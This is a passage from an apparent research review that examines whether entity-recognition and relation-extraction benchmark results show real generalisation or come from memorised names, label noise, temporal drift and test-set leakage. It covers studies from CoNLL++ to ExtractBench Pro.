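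The evidence that the date of RoBERTa's pretraining text affects how well it generalises is weak. Liu and Ritter continued its pretraining on news from each year between 2007 and 2019, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the year and the change in F1 from the old test to the new one. But all 13 versions scored between 92.7% and 93.3% on 2020 news, and a spread that small is about what training runs produce anyway. Their conclusion that drift is the main reason some taggers generalise better than others is too strong. BERT's pretraining text ends at about the same time as RoBERTa's, yet BERT-base lost 3.7 points on 2020 news and RoBERTa-base gained 1.1.

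Drift also affects entity recognition on social media. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) reports that scores fall by an average of 2.4 points on later posts, compared with less than 1 point for topic classification and sentiment analysis. The paper attributes this to new names appearing and old ones changing their meaning.

The CoNLL++ results are weaker evidence about memorisation than about adaptive overfitting, because Liu and Ritter do not report how many of the 2020 names occur in the 1996 training data. Countries and cities stay in the news for decades, while most of the people change. The best taggers lost no accuracy despite this turnover, but there are no separate scores for new names.

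Wrong labels are another reason to be careful with small leads on the old test. LUKE's score of 94.3% is close to the 95.5% agreement between Liu and Ritter's own labels and the original ones. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) found that progress on the old test had levelled off, and they released a version of the test that corrects its systematic errors. At scores this high, a gain of a few tenths of a point may only mean that a tagger reproduces the original annotators' habits more closely.

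### Moving relation classifiers between datasets

Relation classifiers' scores drop much more when they are tested on another dataset, though the labels change along with the text. Arzt and colleagues used three datasets and kept only relations about people's lives, such as place of birth. NYT has automatic labels. TACRED-RE is a version of TACRED in which professional annotators relabelled the difficult examples. Biographical consists of Wikipedia sentences that a program matched to databases. Two names are marked in each sentence, so the classifier only has to choose the relation.

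The models tested were DeBERTa, which is similar to BERT, and LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows macro F1, which averages the F1 of each label so that rare relations count as much as common ones. NYT and TACRED-RE share five relations and a label for "none".

| Trained on | Model | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYT | DeBERTa | 81% | 26% |
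| NYT | LLaMA | 87% | 45% |
| TACRED-RE | DeBERTa | 72% | 53% |
| TACRED-RE | LLaMA | 82% | 62% |

The size of the drop from 81% to 26% depends heavily on how F1 is averaged. On TACRED-RE, the DeBERTa model trained on NYT had an F1 of 85% for "none", 34% for places lived, 21% for place of death, 10% for children, 5% for religion and 0% for place of birth. Pooling all the examples gives a micro F1 of 71%, compared with 77% for the model trained on TACRED-RE and tested on NYT. The micro F1 is much higher than the macro F1 of 26% because "none" is common and easy to predict. The macro F1 better reflects the poor results on rare relations, but some of these have very few test examples.

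Religion in NYT is an extreme case. The published recall figures are consistent with there being only five test sentences for it, of which LLaMA got four right and DeBERTa one after training on TACRED-RE. That difference of three sentences accounts for nearly all of LLaMA's nine-point lead in the last column.

Mismatched labels explain part of the loss. TACRED-RE distinguishes the city, state and country of a person's birth, while NYT has one label for all three. Arzt and colleagues merged the finer labels before comparing the datasets, and this alone raised DeBERTa's score on TACRED-RE itself from 62% to 72%. They could not fully reconcile the "none" labels, because it is unclear whether "none" in NYT means that two names have no relation or only that they have none of the relations on the dataset's list.

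Noisy annotation affects both training and testing. One NYT sentence reports that Henryk Tomaszewski died at home in Warsaw, but it is labelled as giving Warsaw as his place of birth. DeBERTa, trained on TACRED-RE, found only 4% of the birthplaces labelled in NYT, but some of the answers counted as errors must be correct readings of the text. A model can also score higher on a new dataset when its training data has the same labelling faults. On the four labels common to all three datasets, LLaMA scored 65% on NYT after training on Biographical and 55% after training on TACRED-RE. Arzt and colleagues attribute the difference to labels in both NYT and Biographical that the text does not support. The model trained on Biographical labelled a sentence calling Arne Duncan the chief executive of Chicago's public schools as giving a birthplace, as NYT does.

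Memorisation could explain another part of the loss, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. With instructions alone, LLaMA scored 58% on TACRED-RE. Adding five examples from NYT lowered this to 52%, and training on about 7,000 NYT sentences lowered it to 45%. The trained model often answered "none" even when the relation was obvious, as in "My name is Ruben and I am from Holland". A model that had memorised pairs of names would do this when given an unfamiliar pair, but so would a model that had learned from wrong labels that words such as "born" and "from" are unreliable clues. To separate these explanations, researchers could correct the NYT training labels by hand, leave the names as they are, and train again. Any improvement on TACRED-RE would then come from the corrected labels.

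Arzt and colleagues trained each model only once, and their results are mixed on whether a higher score on a model's own training dataset is a sign of poor transfer. LLaMA beat DeBERTa on NYT and also transferred better to TACRED-RE, but on Biographical it scored 30% against DeBERTa's 48%.

### ENT, a benchmark of mostly new facts

A benchmark designed for new facts avoids the problem of matching two sets of labels, because training and test follow the same rules. Gan and colleagues built one called ENT (for "extract new triples") in four steps:

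1. They took sets of facts from Wikidata, each with a short description from Wikipedia. They kept only facts directly connected to the main entities, and only the 200 most common relations.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, expanded each description into a paragraph that had to include every name.
3. A program checked that each name appeared exactly as in the triple. If not, the model rewrote the paragraph, and Gan and colleagues discarded paragraphs that still lacked a name.
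4. In a new conversation, the model answered yes or no to whether the paragraph implied each triple. They removed every triple with a "no".

The resulting dataset has 62,609 paragraphs and 347,452 distinct triples. In its test set, 61.7% of triples are absent from the training set, compared with 10.4% in NYT and 8.9% in WebNLG. These figures count any triple without an exact match in training, even if parts of it appear there.

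The same language model wrote the text and judged it, so it could have missed its own mistakes. Gan and colleagues therefore had five people check 100 paragraphs. The checkers judged 97% to 98% of the triples accurate and found 4% to 6% missing. In one error, a paragraph describes Unknown Mortal Orchestra as a New Zealand band, but the triple gives its country of origin as the United States. Missing triples unfairly lower a system's precision. One paragraph describes the performer Min as a singer, songwriter and actress, but only "singer" is labelled, so a system that extracts all three has two marked wrong.

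Gan and colleagues retrained nine BERT-based systems, published between 2020 and 2023, on ENT. The last two columns cover paragraphs in which fewer than a fifth of the triples are new and paragraphs in which every triple is new.

| System | NYT | WebNLG | ENT | ENT, few new triples | ENT, all triples new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CasRel | 89.0% | 86.4% | 62.2% | – | – |
| TPLinker | 92.0% | 86.7% | 72.9% | 83.2% | 63.4% |
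| SPN | 92.3% | 84.3% | 77.4% | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| PRGC | 92.7% | 88.5% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 69.9% |
| BiRTE | 92.8% | 89.3% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| OneRel | 92.9% | 91.0% | 80.8% | 89.5% | 72.8% |
| GRTE | 93.4% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 91.2% | 74.5% |
| UniRel | 93.4% | 91.1% | 79.8% | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| OD-RTE | 93.9% | 92.5% | 80.3% | 90.3% | 72.0% |

As the share of new triples rises across six groups of paragraphs, the average F1 of the eight systems falls from 86.8% to 86.1%, 82.0%, 76.8%, 71.6% and 71.3%. Gan and colleagues take this as evidence that new facts are the main source of difficulty. They also ruled out long paragraphs as the cause, because scores fell by another two or three points when they cut the text into pieces of one or two sentences and retrained three of the systems.

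Rare relations are harder to rule out as a cause of the 15-point decline, because paragraphs with more new triples also tend to have rarer relations and more new names. Grouping the paragraphs by their rarest relation gives a slightly larger drop, from 88.1% to 70.9%. Gan and colleagues do not report scores that vary one factor while holding the other constant, so the 15-point decline does not isolate the effect of novelty.

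Even so, the systems handled ENT's new facts much better than those in rearranged NYT, where their scores were about 65% on partially seen triples and below 50% on unseen ones. ENT's paragraphs nearly always state the labelled facts, while NYT's sentences often do not. Some of ENT's triples are also easy to work out from the names, such as (Dennis Taylor, family name, Taylor). ENT's paragraphs were all written by a single language model, so they are probably more uniform than newspaper prose. The low scores on rearranged NYT therefore overstate how hard it is to extract a new fact that the text states clearly, and the scores on ENT may understate it.

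The ranking of systems on new facts also differs between the two benchmarks. In ENT, UniRel is sixth of eight on paragraphs with few new triples but first on paragraphs with only new triples, where it leads TPLinker by 12.7 points. On the unseen triples of rearranged NYT, UniRel trails TPLinker by two points.

### Sentences without any triple

Every paragraph in ENT contains triples, a simplification it shares with the older benchmarks. Saini and colleagues removed this simplification from NYT by restoring sentences without triples, and OneRel's score fell by 14 points. The eight other systems they tested this way lost between 14 and 23 points.

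Precision and F1 depend heavily on how many sentences labelled as having no triples the test contains. Saini and colleagues used about one for each sentence with triples, and OneRel produced roughly 0.6 false triples for each one they added. The collection they drew from has about 2.6 for each sentence with triples. At that ratio, OneRel's precision would be about 47% and its F1 about 62%. However, some of these sentences may state a fact that Freebase lacked, in which case a triple counted as false may be correct.

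Training on sentences without triples made most systems less likely to extract triples. OneRel's precision on the mixed test rose by 15 points, but its recall fell by almost as much, so its F1 barely improved. CasRel and the similar system TDEER hardly changed and still extracted triples from sentences that had none.

Saini and colleagues split the task by training a separate BERT classifier to predict which relations, if any, a sentence expresses. They passed only sentences with at least one predicted relation to the extraction systems. All nine systems did better this way than when trained on both sentences that express relations and sentences that don't, and the best F1 rose from 82.0% to 83.9%. On another version of the NYT data, the filter helped five systems and slightly hurt four.

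The filter also almost restored the systems' ranking on the usual test. GRTE leads on that test, but BiRTE leads when each system has to recognise sentences without triples by itself, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.69. With the filter, GRTE leads again and the correlation with the usual ranking is 0.97. The usual test therefore ranks the systems quite well on extracting triples from sentences that contain them, but less well on recognising sentences without any.

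### Whether the order of systems survives

A leaderboard would still be useful for choosing among systems if all their scores fell equally. The correlations in this table come from the published scores.

| Comparison | Systems | Rank correlation | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003: original test and 2020 news | 19 | 0.77 | LUKE on both |
| CoNLL-2003: original test and new split of the 1996 data | 17 | 0.77 | LUKE on both |
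| NYT and WebNLG | 9 | 0.92 | OD-RTE on both |
| NYT and ENT | 9 | 0.75 | OD-RTE, then GRTE |
| WebNLG and ENT | 9 | 0.60 | OD-RTE, then GRTE |
| NYT without and with sentences that have no triple | 9 | 0.69 | GRTE, then BiRTE |

With nine systems, a correlation below about 0.70 could easily arise by chance. The systems' rankings on NYT and WebNLG are very similar, but about nine in ten test triples in each dataset also appear in its training data, so the similarity is weak evidence that either ranking would hold on new facts.

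Systems rank in broadly the same order on NYT and ENT, and the same five take the top five places on both, but the order within those five is, if anything, reversed (a correlation of about −0.4). Researchers found a similar result on the SROIE receipts when they held out whole businesses, and the order changed more on the rearranged triple datasets than on ENT. Gan and colleagues ran each system with the settings its authors had chosen for older datasets. Those settings may suit ENT better for some systems than for others, which could explain part of the reordering on ENT.

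Small leads are the least likely to hold on new data. Of the 17 pairs of systems at least one point apart on NYT, 15 keep their order on ENT, compared with 13 of the 18 closer pairs, excluding one tie. A larger lead can still disappear when two systems differ in pretraining. A later version of Flair scored 1.3 points above a RoBERTa tagger on 1996 news but 4.0 points below it on 2020 news.

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested whether such leads depend on using one customary split of the data. They compared six part-of-speech taggers, which label words as nouns, verbs and so on. On the customary split of a Wall Street Journal collection, each tagger was significantly better than the one ranked below it. Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparisons on 20 random splits. Four of the five leads remained significant on at least 19 of them. The fifth,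 the Stanford tagger's 0.13-point lead over LAPOS, was significant on only one split, and Stanford did worse than LAPOS on two. On a relabelled version of much of the same text, Stanford did worse on 14 of 20 splits.

Repeating random splits is a good way to expose leads that depend on how the data happened to be divided, but it cannot expose leads that depend on the source, because every split draws on the same text. In an example from Søgaard and colleagues, random splits favoured the version of another part-of-speech tagger that did worse on news from a different agency. Removing the layer that makes neighbouring labels consistent with each other lowered the tagger's score from 96.2% to 95.2% on random splits. On the other agency's news, removing it raised the score from 92.7% to 93.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

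Changing the labels or the metric can change how systems rank, even when the documents stay the same. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) kept the outputs of two relation extractors fixed and scored them against both the original DocRED labels and a revision that adds missing relations. They measured how much worse each extractor did on relations that span several sentences than on those within one. This gap differed clearly between the extractors under the original labels but not under the revised ones. In *RankShift* (2026), which compares systems that convert page images into text, one system leads when the score counts wrong characters and another leads when it counts matching phrases.

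Elsewhere in machine learning, model rankings have usually held up better than absolute scores when the test data changes. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) found that changing the mix of test data affects rankings less than absolute scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image datasets, but their error rates do not carry over. Rankings may also hold between generated and real text. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for classifying books by subject, ranked models much as two collections of real books did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.78 in an early comparison. ENT lacks such a check, which would require a set of natural paragraphs labelled with equal care.

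### Why entity taggers held up better than triple extractors

The good results on 2020 news and the poor results on new triples are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Liu and Ritter looked for adaptive overfitting by comparing gains, which would not detect repeated facts that raise every system's score by a similar amount.

Names also help more in recognising entities than in identifying the relations between them. One of the 2020 articles mentions Linda Thomas-Greenfield, and a tagger trained on news from 1996 can recognise this as a person's name from its form and the nearby word "ambassador". From the names alone, however, Warsaw could equally be where Henryk Tomaszewski was born, died or lived, so a system has to use the sentence or recall the fact.

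Entity taggers lose this advantage when names are irregular. The biomedical tagger that found most of the new diseases in its own benchmark missed nearly all mentions of COVID-19 after training on one of Kim and Kang's datasets. The success on Reuters news is therefore good evidence that taggers work on well-edited news with ordinary names, but weaker evidence that they work in fields where new names take new forms.

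The old leaderboards can still help someone choosing a system to draw up a shortlist. The final choice requires a test on recent text from the intended source, and the test must be large if the candidates are close. *PubTables-v2* (2025) tested the effect of sample size for systems that extract tables from documents, by drawing small samples from a test set of 7,680 pages. Samples of 63 pages put about 90% of all pairs of systems in the right order, but only 67% of pairs that were adjacent in the ranking. Fewer than 1% of the samples reproduced the whole ranking.

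## Large language models, whose training text is mostly unknown

People can prompt a large language model to extract information by describing the task in ordinary words, sometimes with a few worked examples. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a labelled dataset. Either way, the model has already been pretrained on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, that most developers do not publish.

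Researchers can still compare a test set with the fine-tuning data, but they usually cannot compare it with the pretraining text. A name missing from the fine-tuning data may have appeared many times in pretraining. BERT posed a similar problem, but its pretraining text was known. Pretraining text collected from the web can also include the benchmark's own files.

CoNLL-2003 includes the sentence "Havel praises Czech native Albright as friend". A language model could have met its contents during pretraining in several forms:

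- other texts that make clear that Havel is a person;
- the news report that contains the sentence;
- the benchmark file, which gives the sentence with its labels.

Training on the benchmark file raises a model's score most, because the file contains the annotators' decisions on doubtful cases. For example, CoNLL-2003 labels "Czech" as miscellaneous, where a reader might expect a place. Background knowledge, such as who Havel is, also raises the score, but it is useful on new text too.

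### Searching for leaked test items

The clearest evidence of leakage is a model that can recite test items, because it is very unlikely to produce a long question and its answer word for word by chance. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, which have had only pretraining, reproduce complete test questions along with reference answers that were not in their input. Giving these items no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Failure to recite an item is weaker evidence that it did not leak, because a model may benefit from an item without being able to recite it. The study is about questions and answers, so it does not show how far leakage affects benchmarks made of labelled sentences.

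Developers can search their own training text for benchmark items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source language models, looked for eight-word sequences shared with benchmark items and removed the documents that matched closely. It describes contamination as rare because the highest rate in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents. But it removed 197,149 matches for 18 benchmarks, or about 11,000 per benchmark on average, which could be enough to expose a model to many test items repeatedly.

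They removed matches only for the benchmarks on which they report results, and the method cannot find paraphrased or translated items. Such copies can still raise scores. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model research, cites experiments in which altered test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same field.

Searching for word sequences also works poorly for extraction benchmarks. Files for named entity recognition often put each word on its own line with its label, so a search for the plain sentence could miss them. The same search could flag the original news report, which contains no labels. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of French and English models, found false positives when searching open training collections for test questions. It also found that real leakage, in the form of whole test sets included late in training, substantially affected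 its models' scores.

Another approach needs no access to the training text. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) examines how a model's predictions change when the prompt contains other examples from the same dataset. Datasets used in training consistently scored near 100% on its contamination scale. Some datasets not used in training reached 60%, and news articles scored among the highest of these, so an intermediate score for a benchmark of news sentences would be hard to interpret.

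### Eight language models beside older taggers

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, each with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models rewrote each sentence with labels around the names. Two of the four datasets, ACE2005 and the biomedical GENIA, include names inside other names. The table shows the F1 scores.

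| System | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | ACE2005 | GENIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best older tagger in the comparison | 93.6% | 92.1% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| Best of the eight fine-tuned models | 93.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 79.7% |
| Average of the eight, labels in brackets | 93.6% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 79.0% |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples | 90.9% | 82.2% | 73.6% | 64.4% |

The fine-tuned models roughly match the older taggers on news but trail them on GENIA. LLaMA's lead of 0.2 points on CoNLL-2003 comes from a single training run and is no larger than the difference between two ways of fine-tuning the same model. LUKE, which was not in the comparison, did slightly better in Liu and Ritter's tests.

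Zhan and colleagues then asked whether the models recognise names or merely remember their labels. They ran two tests on CoNLL-2003 and on CleanCoNLL, a corrected version:

1. They prompted the models with five examples and no fine-tuning. If the models had memorised the labels in pretraining, they should have done well. All of them scored far below their fine-tuned versions.
2. They replaced the labels for organisations, people, places and miscellaneous names with A, B, C and D, then fine-tuned the models on the new labels. Average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, whether or not the prompt explained the letters.

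They conclude that the models do not rely on memorised links between names and labels. The tests do not support so broad a conclusion.

Each letter always stands for the same label, so a model can memorise "Havel, B" from the training data as easily as "Havel, person". The lookup programs described earlier would get exactly the same score after the change, and the test therefore cannot detect this kind of memorisation. It can detect dependence on the original label words, as when a model reproduces a leaked benchmark file. The small changes in score are good evidence that such reproduction contributes little to the fine-tuned results.

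The prompting test is evidence that models cannot easily recall the labels from pretraining. It does not address names memorised during fine-tuning, and a low score without fine-tuning has other possible causes. A model may correctly label Havel as a person but not have learned that this dataset labels "Czech" as miscellaneous. The output format can affect the score even more. When Zhan and colleagues required fine-tuned models to give the exact character positions of each name, average F1 on CoNLL-2003 was 61.6%, compared with 92.4% when they ignored the positions.

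*A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its average F1 on 20 public datasets was 56.8% without training on them, and a version fine-tuned on them reached 85.2%. On CoNLL-2003, the scores were 79.0% and 94.4%. The labelled data clearly helped, but the gain could come from learning the annotation rules, memorising names or both.

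CleanCoNLL is also a weak safeguard against memorisation. Zhan and colleagues chose it because users have to rebuild it on their own computers, so the finished file is unlikely to be in pretraining text. But it is a corrected version of CoNLL-2003 with the same sentences and most of the same labels, so a model that had seen the original would still have an advantage.

Their analysis of LLaMA's errors also suggests that stored knowledge influences its answers. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", LLaMA labelled "Permian" as a place, while the dataset labels it as miscellaneous. Wrong labels made up 38% of LLaMA's errors, compared with 29% for an older BERT-based tagger, and the researchers suspect a conflict between pretraining knowledge and the annotation rules. Scoring seen and unseen names separately would test this more directly.

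### Counting gains on trained and untrained pairs

Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, made this separation for a related task, matching biomedical terms to database identifiers. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 on 200 term-identifier pairs from each of three vocabularies, then tested it on those pairs and on the remaining ones. Two of the vocabularies, the Gene Ontology (parts of cells, among other things) and the Human Phenotype Ontology (signs of disease), use arbitrary codes as identifiers, such as GO:0005634 for the nucleus. The third uses gene symbols, which resemble the names of their proteins, as TP53 resembles "tumor protein p53".

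The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning, calculated from the published shares of answers that became right, became wrong or stayed the same.

| Task | Trained pairs | Untrained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology: term to code | 0.5% → 3.0% | 0.5% → 0.6% |
| Gene Ontology: term to code | 2.5% → 79.5% | 2.4% → 1.3% |
| Gene symbol to protein name | 26.0% → 70.5% | 22.7% → 30.6% |
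| Protein name to gene symbol | 71.0% → 93.5% | 73.8% → 76.2% |

On the Gene Ontology, accuracy across all of the roughly 1,800 pairs rose from 2.4% to 9.8%. The whole gain came from 200 memorised pairs, and the model got slightly worse on the pairs outside its fine-tuning data.

The gene results include some real generalisation, but the paper's headline figure of 13.9% overstates it. After fine-tuning, wrong answers became right for 13.9% of untrained gene symbols, but right answers became wrong for another 6.0%, a net gain of 7.9 points. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helped the model use links it had already learned in pretraining. If so, a poor result before fine-tuning does not rule out stored knowledge, which further weakens the prompting test on CoNLL-2003.

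Unlike in ordinary extraction, the input in this task contains no passage from which to work out the answer. The task most resembles the step after extraction, when a system assigns a database code to each name it has found.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models on new names

The Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha* can be used to compare both approaches on seen and unseen names. Its text is the ancient epic Mahābhārata, and its 5,000 test verses deliberately include rare names. About half of the test mentions have wording that does not occur in the training set. The table shows results with five broad labels, such as person and place.

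| Model | Recall on seen names | Recall on unseen names | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 24.0% | 79.8% |
| ByT5, fine-tuned | 81.9% | 22.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 25.1% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 30.4% | 17.8% | 17.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B, prompted | 59.3% | 26.5% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3% | 67.2% | 66.3% |

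Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 18 points on seen names but by less than 1 point on unseen ones. Qwen gained 51 points on seen names and 7 on unseen ones. Fine-tuning also made Gemma mark far fewer wrong names, so the model learned more than a list of names.

Gemini's results help show how much of the gap comes from fine-tuning. Nobody trained it on this dataset's labels, yet its recall was still 19 points lower on unseen names. Some of that gap is probably due to the unseen names being harder or rarer. The fine-tuned models had gaps of 50 to 60 points, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain their results. The comparison is imperfect because each Gemini prompt included five labelled examples similar to the test verse, and these may have contained some of the seen names.

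Gemini's high recall on unseen names does not prove that it can recognise names it has not seen before. The Mahābhārata is widely available, and the benchmark's makers acknowledge that it may have been in Gemini's pretraining data, although their labels are new. Gemini is also a stronger model than the ones they fine-tuned. The prompt told it to mark doubtful cases as names, which raises recall but lowers precision. Even so, its overall F1 was 71.1%, compared with 63.8% for the best fine-tuned model.

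Gemini also did better on the ambiguous names, whose correct label is not their most common one. Choosing among 18 detailed labels, it got 59.5% of them right, compared with 24% to 32% for the three fine-tuned models with published figures. Part of the difference is that Gemini missed fewer names, but it also mislabelled a smaller share of the names it found (31%, compared with 50% to 57% for the fine-tuned models). The benchmark's makers conclude that fine-tuned models default to the most common label. This is plausible, but the published figures combine all wrong labels, so they do not show how often the most common one was the error.

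### New form templates

In *Problem Solved?*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) found a similar contrast on VRDU's registration forms. They fine-tuned two layout models and tested them on known and new templates, alongside prompted language models.

| Model | F1 on known templates | F1 on new templates |
|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3, fine-tuned | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| ERNIE-Layout, fine-tuned | 66.3% | 39.7% |
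| GPT-4o, prompted with text | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted with page images | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-vision, prompted with page images | 89.0% | 89.1% |

The text prompts contained no example forms, so they gave the prompted GPT-4o no advantage on the "known" templates over the "new" ones. Its nearly equal scores on the two groups suggest that they are about equally hard, so the new templates probably caused the fine-tuned models' losses of 27 and 41 points. The absolute scores of the fine-tuned models are less informative, because 60% on known templates is low for LayoutLMv3, which did far better on SROIE. The collection also has only three templates, and the pretraining data of these older language models may have included similar public forms.

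Companies with private documents can reduce the overlap between their test documents and both the fine-tuning data and the pretraining text. In *Closing Cost-Quality Gap in Document VLMs* (2026), the test documents share no company names, personal names, taxpayer numbers or account numbers with the fine-tuning data, and they come from different workflows with different layouts. Because the benchmarks are internal, the documents are also less likely to be in pretraining text. That text could still include the names of well-known companies, but it should not include their account numbers.

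### Text newer than the model

Every language model has a training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. A document published later cannot have been in that data, so researchers can compare how well a model extracts information from older and newer documents.

In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the title, year, source, author and links to research from online articles about AI and work. Of these articles, 27 were newer than April 2025, the latest training cutoff among the three models.

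| Model | Accuracy on older articles | Accuracy on newer articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3% | 85.2% |

Shafqat and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure did not inflate the results. But they also acknowledge that the newer articles were easier, as most came from major outlets with a uniform structure, and this undermines their conclusion. If the newer articles were 20 points easier and exposure added 8 points to the older ones, GPT-5 would still score 12 points higher on the newer articles, as it did. The comparison can rule out a large benefit from exposure only if the two groups are about equally hard.

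*MeXtract* (2025) reports steadier scores for extracting details such as the year, link and licence from scientific papers. Qwen2.5, with 3 billion parameters, averaged around 58% on papers from each year between 2023 and 2025. If training on the older papers had helped the model much, its score should have been lower on the 2025 papers, unless those happened to be easier by enough to make up the difference.

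Researchers can control for difficulty by giving the same documents to models with different cutoffs. Suppose model A's training text ends in April 2025 and model B's in December 2025. If B's lead over A is larger on articles from mid-2025 than on articles from 2026, which are in neither model's training text, B's exposure to the mid-2025 articles is a likely reason. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a related check. It compares models with different cutoffs on questions about annual reports, where the reports, questions and answers were kept off the public web until release.

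A document written after a model's training cutoff can still contain older facts that the model may have learned in training. An article from 2026 may mention that Warsaw is in Poland, and a model can output that relation from memory. To test whether a model extracts relations from the text itself, researchers would have to score only facts that arose after the cutoff, such as a new appointment, or facts that contradict what the model is likely to have learned.

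### Current models on invented documents

Another way to avoid testing models on facts they may have seen in training is to invent the documents. For *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that fill realistic layouts with fictional data and record the correct answers at the same time. The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 100 documents with 2,622 pages and 144,141 values to extract. The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, one of the systems compared.

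| System | Documents with every value right | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent | 61% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent | 59% | 96.3% |
| LlamaExtract, highest tier | 56% | 92.7% |

These systems cannot have memorised the invented records, so their high F1 scores are strong evidence that they can extract values by reading. Zhang and colleagues report that many systems now exceed 95% on most older extraction benchmarks. Leakage may have raised some of those scores, but the results on invented documents show that current systems can extract most values correctly without it.

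Some documents test whether a system follows the text when it conflicts with a word's usual meaning. One hotel statement counts any company booking for 11 or more clients as "hosted", whatever form the company used, so a booking for 30 clients on a gift form belongs under "hosted" rather than "gift". On the 14 documents with such terms, Opus 5.5 had an F1 of 98.5% and GPT-6 Astra 99.5%.

The rate of perfect documents is lower partly because Zhang and colleagues kept tasks that few or none of their trial systems had extracted perfectly, and then included some of those systems in the final comparison. The 61% is therefore not an estimate for ordinary invoices or forms. Missing one rule can also make many values wrong. One report on investment holdings has a note that later tables replace earlier ones, and a system that overlooks the latest replacement could get 308 of 3,986 values wrong.

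The benchmark is now public, so later models may have been trained on its documents. Its programs can generate new documents with different values, so researchers could keep a fresh set private. A difference between a model's scores on the public and private sets would be evidence of leakage, provided the same programs produced both sets at the same level of difficulty.
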